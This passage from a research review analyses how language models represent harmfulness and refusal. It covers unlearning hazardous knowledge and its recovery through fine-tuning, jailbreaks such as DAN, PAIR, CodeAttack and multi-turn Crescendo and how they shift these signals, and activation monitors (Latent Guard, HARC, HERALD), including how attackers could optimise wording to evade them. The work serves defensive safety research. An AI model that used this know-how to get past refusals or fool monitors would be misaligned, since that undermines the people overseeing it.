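| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The multi-layer loss reduced toxicity more than the other tested methods in all four models, though the gains in Mistral, Qwen and Olmo were small. Tests on Llama support the explanation about layers. Changing one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while changing three or more reduced it more on average, especially in the middle and later layers.

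The contrast with dangerous knowledge is less clear than the paper suggests. Standard RMU improved the dangerous-knowledge score substantially only in Mistral, so it did poorly on both tasks in the other three models. The new dangerous-knowledge method failed completely on Llama, where its score of 0.00 implies that general knowledge had fallen to about chance. The two new losses also differ in their targets, the tokens they use and the number of layers. Applying the multi-layer loss to hazardous biology would show whether toxicity needs a special method or the new loss is simply better. Measuring toxicity after removing dangerous knowledge, and the reverse, would test whether the two share anything.

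### Unlearning refusal in one area

Researchers can also unlearn the tendency to refuse. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, made two models less likely to give their usual refusals in one area, then measured refusals in seven. These are some of the refusal rates for Mistral-7B:

| Requests about | Before | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | "Safety" refusals unlearned |
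|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had little effect outside cybersecurity and safety, and in Qwen2.5-7B even safety refusals fell only from 98% to 91%. This counts against the simplest version of Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis about fine-tuning. If training had damaged one refusal signal shared by all harms, refusals of toxic and biased requests should have fallen sharply too. Training may instead have weakened the connection between cybersecurity and refusal.

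The effect of unlearning "safety" refusals spread much further, but the researchers drew the safety prompts from general benchmarks of harmful requests. The category probably covers many kinds of harm, which could explain the spread even if a safety concept plays no special role. Mushtaq and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, but they measured refusal, not whether the models volunteered harmful advice.

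They also compared directions for the different areas at an early layer of Mistral. The safety direction overlapped with activations from every other area, while the cybersecurity direction overlapped mainly with safety. This matches the pattern of lost refusals, but two interventions are too few to show that overlap predicts how far the loss spreads. Adding examples of refusals from the other areas to the training fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals after the safety intervention, but restored its bias refusals only to 56.5%. Selective changes are possible, but they take extra training and don't always succeed.

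### Damage that standard tests miss

Unlearning can cause serious losses even when a model's MMLU score drops only slightly. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that models could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested four methods, including RMU. Some questions used keywords from the forgotten material in an innocent context, such as mixing ingredients for cooking. For the rest, they trained another language model to find questions on broader topics that the unlearned model answered badly.

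Up to 75.2% of the keyword questions and 98.7% of the broader ones got answers with the lowest possible quality rating. These answers were often incomplete or gibberish. The 98.7% figure doesn't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use, because the search rewarded questions that caused them. The 75.2% figure is more worrying because those questions came from the forget set, not from a search for weaknesses.

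It also contrasts sharply with the 97–99% that Zhang and colleagues reported for related harmless questions. The two studies used different methods and retain sets, and Ko and colleagues trained three of their four models until they gave no harmful answers to the forgotten requests. When they tried to repair the holes by adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning, new holes appeared, and models that answered harmless questions better tended to keep more of the harmful content.

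### Whether the knowledge comes back

A low benchmark score doesn't prove that a model's knowledge is gone. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowers Zephyr's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% by redirecting activations while the model runs. The method doesn't change any weights, so any knowledge stored in them must still be there.

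Stronger tests can also be misleading. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, linear probes recovered little from models after unlearning with RMU. An automated attack got a hazardous answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Yet fine-tuning an unlearned Mistral model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its score.

Since the forget set contains the missing information, that recovery could be new learning. Fine-tuning on data without the answers is a better test, because such data can't teach them to the model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites several studies in which forgotten answers came back this way. In one, by Deeb and Roger, training on some of the forgotten facts restored others that weren't in the training data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect largely to syntax, so harmless text can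 restore forgotten material that has the same sentence structure.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on various datasets still weakened the unlearning from its own method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's activations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changing minor components made the unlearning last longer.

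To see how models behave when they never learned the hazardous material, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on dangerous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia text had no effect on their scores for hazardous biology. The same Wikipedia fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that pushes activations on harmful text away from their original directions.

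Most unlearning therefore looks more like blocking an ability than erasing it. The same was true of pruning, where 30 harmful examples brought back much of the lost ability. Blocking can still be useful when a company controls the weights. McKinney and colleagues, for example, could often restore their unlearning after fine-tuning by reapplying the same stored weight change. Blocking offers much less protection once anyone can download and train the model.

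A model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models worse at this, so combining it with filtering protected against more attacks. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

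### What shared and separate mechanisms predict

Suppose a harmful answer requires knowledge of its subject and a component that all harmful answers share. Removing one or the other would have different effects:

| Removed | Harmful biology answer | Harmful chemistry answer | Harmless biology answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| Knowledge of biology | no | yes | no |
| Shared component | no | no | yes |

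The WMDP results resemble the second row and the ripple effect resembles the third. A shared component means that 100 examples can reduce many kinds of harmful answer, but it also makes selective removal difficult. For example, a developer who wanted a model to write malware for authorised security tests but never to help with biological weapons couldn't achieve this by removing the component the two share.

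Removing knowledge is more selective, but it has to be done subject by subject. Removing dangerous knowledge of biology leaves dangerous knowledge of chemistry in place, and every removal risks damaging harmless knowledge in related fields such as virology.

Relearning could test whether the shared component exists. Researchers could train a model to unlearn many kinds of harmful answers, then fine-tune it only on harmful answers about fraud. If a single block had suppressed every kind, answers about weapons should return too. If each kind had its own block, only the fraud answers should return.

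## Attacks and defences that act on one signal

If a model assesses harm at one stage and refuses at a later one, it can classify a request as harmful and still answer it. Attackers can exploit this separation, but it may also help defenders, because an attack on refusal could leave the harmfulness signal intact for a monitor to read.

A jailbreak prompt could exploit the two stages in either of these ways:

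| The attack lowers | The model | A monitor that reads harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | answers | flags the request |
| Harmfulness, and refusal as a result | answers | misses the request |

Such a monitor is useful only if many real jailbreaks work in the first way.

### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues scored jailbreak prompts with the same cluster comparison they had used for plain requests, measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token. Across several kinds of jailbreak, the refusal scores were negative overall, while the harmfulness scores of some prompts stayed high. In slides for a talk, they wrote that models identify the jailbreak prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse, but the measurements support this only for some prompts.

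They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which barely changed the harmfulness signal. This fits Cao and colleagues' results with frozen probes.

Some of the evidence that models recognise harm and comply anyway comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied accepted harmful requests after removing the template tokens that follow the user's message, which lowers refusal rates. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated this on 18 models and found that the drop in refusals came mostly from incoherent replies. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

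Chua and colleagues found that jailbreaks can also lower the harmfulness signal. They tested three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and measured both signals when the attacks succeeded. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR rewords the request, and CodeAttack disguises the request as a programming task.

| Attack | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
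| DAN | high | low | high |
| PAIR | lower than for harmless prompts | high | high |
| CodeAttack | low | low | moderate |

A monitor that reads harmfulness before the answer could catch DAN but would probably miss the other two.

The PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction, but the model answered anyway. This doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress refusal before the answer begins. The pattern also differs between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high levels of both signals, yet PAIR got more harmful answers from Qwen than from Llama. A high value on either direction evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

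Chua and colleagues interpret the last column as a sign that the model recognises the harm again while writing, but too late to change the answer. The evidence is limited because they derived their harmfulness direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with benign ones. A new harmful answer should score high on that direction even if it mostly encodes subject matter. They also measured each attack at the token where its signals peaked, which favours high values.

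### Attacks spread over several messages

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over a conversation in which most messages look innocent. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) studied three such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Crescendo escalates gradually, ActorAttack approaches the subject indirectly, and X-Teaming plans a strategy before it starts.

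Researchers computed harmfulness directions from 100 pairs of harmful and benign goals, each pair on the same topic, and tested them on conversations about other goals. Harmful and benign conversations became easier to tell apart as they went on. The directions worked better when the model was given the whole conversation than when it was given only the latest message or the conversation merged into a single message. The signal therefore depends partly on the earlier conversation, and a monitor that reads one message at a time would miss some of it.

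The harmfulness direction had only weak cosine similarity with a second direction, which Husieva and Alvarez call refusal-related. The harmfulness directions also transferred better between attacks, but even they usually worked best on the attack that produced them. X-Teaming's direction was nearly orthogonal to the other two.

The second direction is the difference between conversations that ended in a harmful answer and those that didn't. It doesn't measure refusal directly, because an attack can also fail when the answer is vague or useless. The two directions also come from different tokens and different comparisons, so we would expect a low cosine similarity even if harm and refusal were closely linked.

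Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't work by suppressing the harmfulness signal. Their experiment can't establish this, because they compared harmful conversations with benign ones and not with the same harmful requests made openly. The signal could be much weaker than it would be for an open request and still separate harmful conversations from benign ones. The signal rises over the conversation, but they acknowledge that this may be because later messages tend to state the harmful aim more explicitly.

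Husieva and Alvarez describe earlier work by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which Llama-3-8B's activations on its own answers moved towards those for benign text as Crescendo conversations progressed. That study used only five handwritten attacks, but its result conflicts with the idea that recognition reliably returns during the answer.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, that reads the harmfulness signal before the model answers, so the system can block replies to requests it flags. It uses the same cluster comparison at the last instruction token. At each layer, it takes the request's cosine similarity to the average harmful activation and subtracts its similarity to the average harmless one. It then averages these differences over all layers and flags the request if the result is zero or more. For example, suppose a model has two layers, and a request's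 similarities to the harmful and harmless averages are 0.7 and 0.5 at the first layer and 0.6 and 0.7 at the second. The score is (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05, so Latent Guard would flag the request.

The monitor needs almost no extra compute, because the model computes these activations anyway. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. Zhao and colleagues also report that the monitor still worked after malicious fine-tuning.

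The persuasion comparison used only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. Zhao and colleagues also tested harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, and Latent Guard did well on those, but they were not worded persuasively.

Mishra and colleagues found a likely reason for Llama Guard 3's low score. When they added persuasive framing to requests that it had flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% of them. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones nearly as well as before, but its threshold was too high for these prompts, and a lower one would have caught many more.

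### Latent Guard with equal false alarms

To compare detectors fairly, Mishra and colleagues gave them all the same number of false alarms. They used 15 chat models and 2,248 reworded requests. Some were harmful requests in slang, persuasive language or jailbreak wording, and others were harmless requests with jailbreak wording or alarming words. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests that each one caught:

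| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard at the last instruction token | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard at the last prompt token | 43.9% |
| Linear probe at the last instruction token | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused on its own. The probe, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, did no better overall than a text-only classifier trained on the same examples. But it ranked persuasion prompts better than that classifier in all 15 models, so activations add useful information in that case.

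Moving Latent Guard to the last prompt token nearly doubled its success, but there it may only be detecting whether the model will refuse. To check, Mishra and colleagues took requests that one model refused and another answered, and measured how well each model's score matched its own decisions. Their statistic, which is 0 if both models score the requests identically, was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. For comparison, using the model's probability of opening with a refusal as the score gives 0.45.

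This supports Zhao and colleagues' original finding about the two tokens across many more models, but it is a problem for monitoring. Of the 38 detectors built from activations, every one that clearly outperformed the model's refusals also closely tracked the model's decisions. Such detectors can give early warning of a refusal, but they tend to fail when the model is fully willing to answer.

Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which misses some refusals. In a sample of 135 replies that this method classed as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Better counting would raise the models' own score, so Latent Guard would fall further behind them at the last instruction token and lose some of its apparent advantage at the last prompt token.

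The study also helps explain why the harmfulness signal seems to survive jailbreaks. With its threshold set using ordinary harmless requests, the probe flagged 72% of the persuasion prompts and 79% of the harmful jailbreak prompts that the models had answered, but also 35% of the reworded harmless requests. The probe may therefore be responding partly to unusual or alarming wording.

### Training the two signals together

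Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, changes the model instead of monitoring it. It trains the model so that harmful requests activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions. If p is the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction, and q is the same for refusal, the loss for a harmful request is

L = max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

A DAN prompt with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises its refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises positive values of p and q. HARC applies the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the model registers harm only once it starts writing. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and penalises changes to its replies to harmless requests.

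The name stands for "Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling", but this loss raises the two signals separately on the same requests, and nothing in it makes one cause the other. However, the two directions became more alike in the trained layers and those after them.

The table shows results before and after training. Harmfulness is a judge model's average score for answers under four attacks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusals of harmless requests.

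| | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, all four attacks | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.523 → 0.148 |
| Harmfulness, CodeAttack only | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |
| XSTest refusals | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% | 4.8% → 6.5% | 0.4% → 3.5% |
| CoCoNot refusals | 7.4% → 8.1% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 2.7% → 14.8% |
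| Average capability | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 | 0.793 → 0.795 | 0.798 → 0.785 |

HARC made the smaller models much safer without increasing over-refusal on average, which was hard to do with the alternatives. DPO, for example, cut the smaller Llama's harmfulness score to 0.067 but made it refuse 49% of the harmless XSTest questions. But HARC made the larger models more likely to refuse, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen refused about five times as many CoCoNot requests as before.

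Ordinary refusal training produced much of the improvement. On three of the attacks, training on refusals and harmless replies alone lowered the smaller Llama's harmfulness score from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding the losses on the two directions lowered it to 0.120, which is causal evidence that the directions matter for safety. The case for applying those losses to both the prompt and the answer is weaker, because applying them to only one worked about as well against attacks. Using both did give the lowest over-refusal on XSTest.

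CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to defend against for all four models. Chua and colleagues examined the activations in the two smaller models and found that, after training, those for CodeAttack prompts still resembled those for harmless prompts. They suggest that HARC can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one where the model has almost none.

### Tracking harm from layer to layer

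*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) examines how the signal changes through the network. At every layer, its detector, HERALD, measures how far the activation of the prompt's last token points along that layer's harmfulness direction. Mohammad and Bayazıt report that this value rises steadily for harmful prompts and stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. A small classifier then uses seven summaries of the values across layers, including the final value, the total rise and the layer where the value first passes a threshold.

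Mohammad and Bayazıt measured accuracy with F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. With activations from OLMo2-7B, HERALD averaged 89.3 over eight datasets, while the best of four separate guard models averaged 87.8. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2 and the best guard scored 96.9. With activations from Llama, Mistral and Qwen, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below the best guard, although the paper says it beats all the guards on this set whichever model supplies the activations.

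The path adds little to these scores. The value at the final layer alone gives 87.8 on average and 96.3 on WildJailbreak.

Their explanation for the success on jailbreaks is also doubtful. They argue that the intent of a jailbreak emerges gradually, which produces a rising path. But the path follows the layers of the network rather than the order of the text, and at the last token even an early layer can draw on the whole prompt. Jailbreaks also crossed the threshold early, at about layer 7, compared with layer 19 for social stereotypes. The directions may partly detect jailbreak wording, since the training data included jailbreaks.

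A rising path isn't universal either. In Chua and colleagues' measurements on Llama, PAIR prompts pointed away from the harmfulness direction at nearly every layer, and CodeAttack prompts stayed near zero throughout. Those directions came from plain harmful requests, which may explain the disagreement. A detector trained on jailbreaks can learn to spot them even if the model doesn't represent them as harmful the way it does plain harmful requests.

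### Attackers who adapt and unfamiliar harms

None of these evaluations let an attacker adapt to the defence. Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on existing kinds of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues used published attack prompts, so even those from PAIR, which normally refines its wording in response to the target model, were not adapted to HARC. Mishra and colleagues did not test activations optimised to evade a monitor. Mohammad and Bayazıt padded jailbreaks with harmless text, which lowered HERALD's F1 on Llama from 86.3 to 81.5 at worst, but they did not test attacks by someone who knows the directions HERALD uses.

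The results are therefore closer to a best case. An attacker who could observe a monitor's score could search for wording that lowers it and still gets an answer. PAIR and CodeAttack already lower the prompt's harmfulness signal in Llama, although they weren't designed to. HARC is weaker still against an attacker with access to the weights, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

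Detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar wording. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the activation monitors had an AUC of at least 0.998 on prompts from familiar sources, but Latent Guard's AUC fell to 0.62 on the reworded set. Earlier probes that learned surface cues had the same weakness.

These studies provide less evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm. None of them left a category, such as fraud, out of a detector's training data and then tested the detector on that category. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories, which is a reason to expect detectors to do somewhat worse on categories they weren't trained on. The nearest evidence is HERALD's results on other datasets. With OLMo2, its F1 was 4.3 points below the best guard on ToxicChat and 8.4 points below on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that many of the harms in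 these datasets are implicit or depend on context, and that their training data may not have covered the range of styles.
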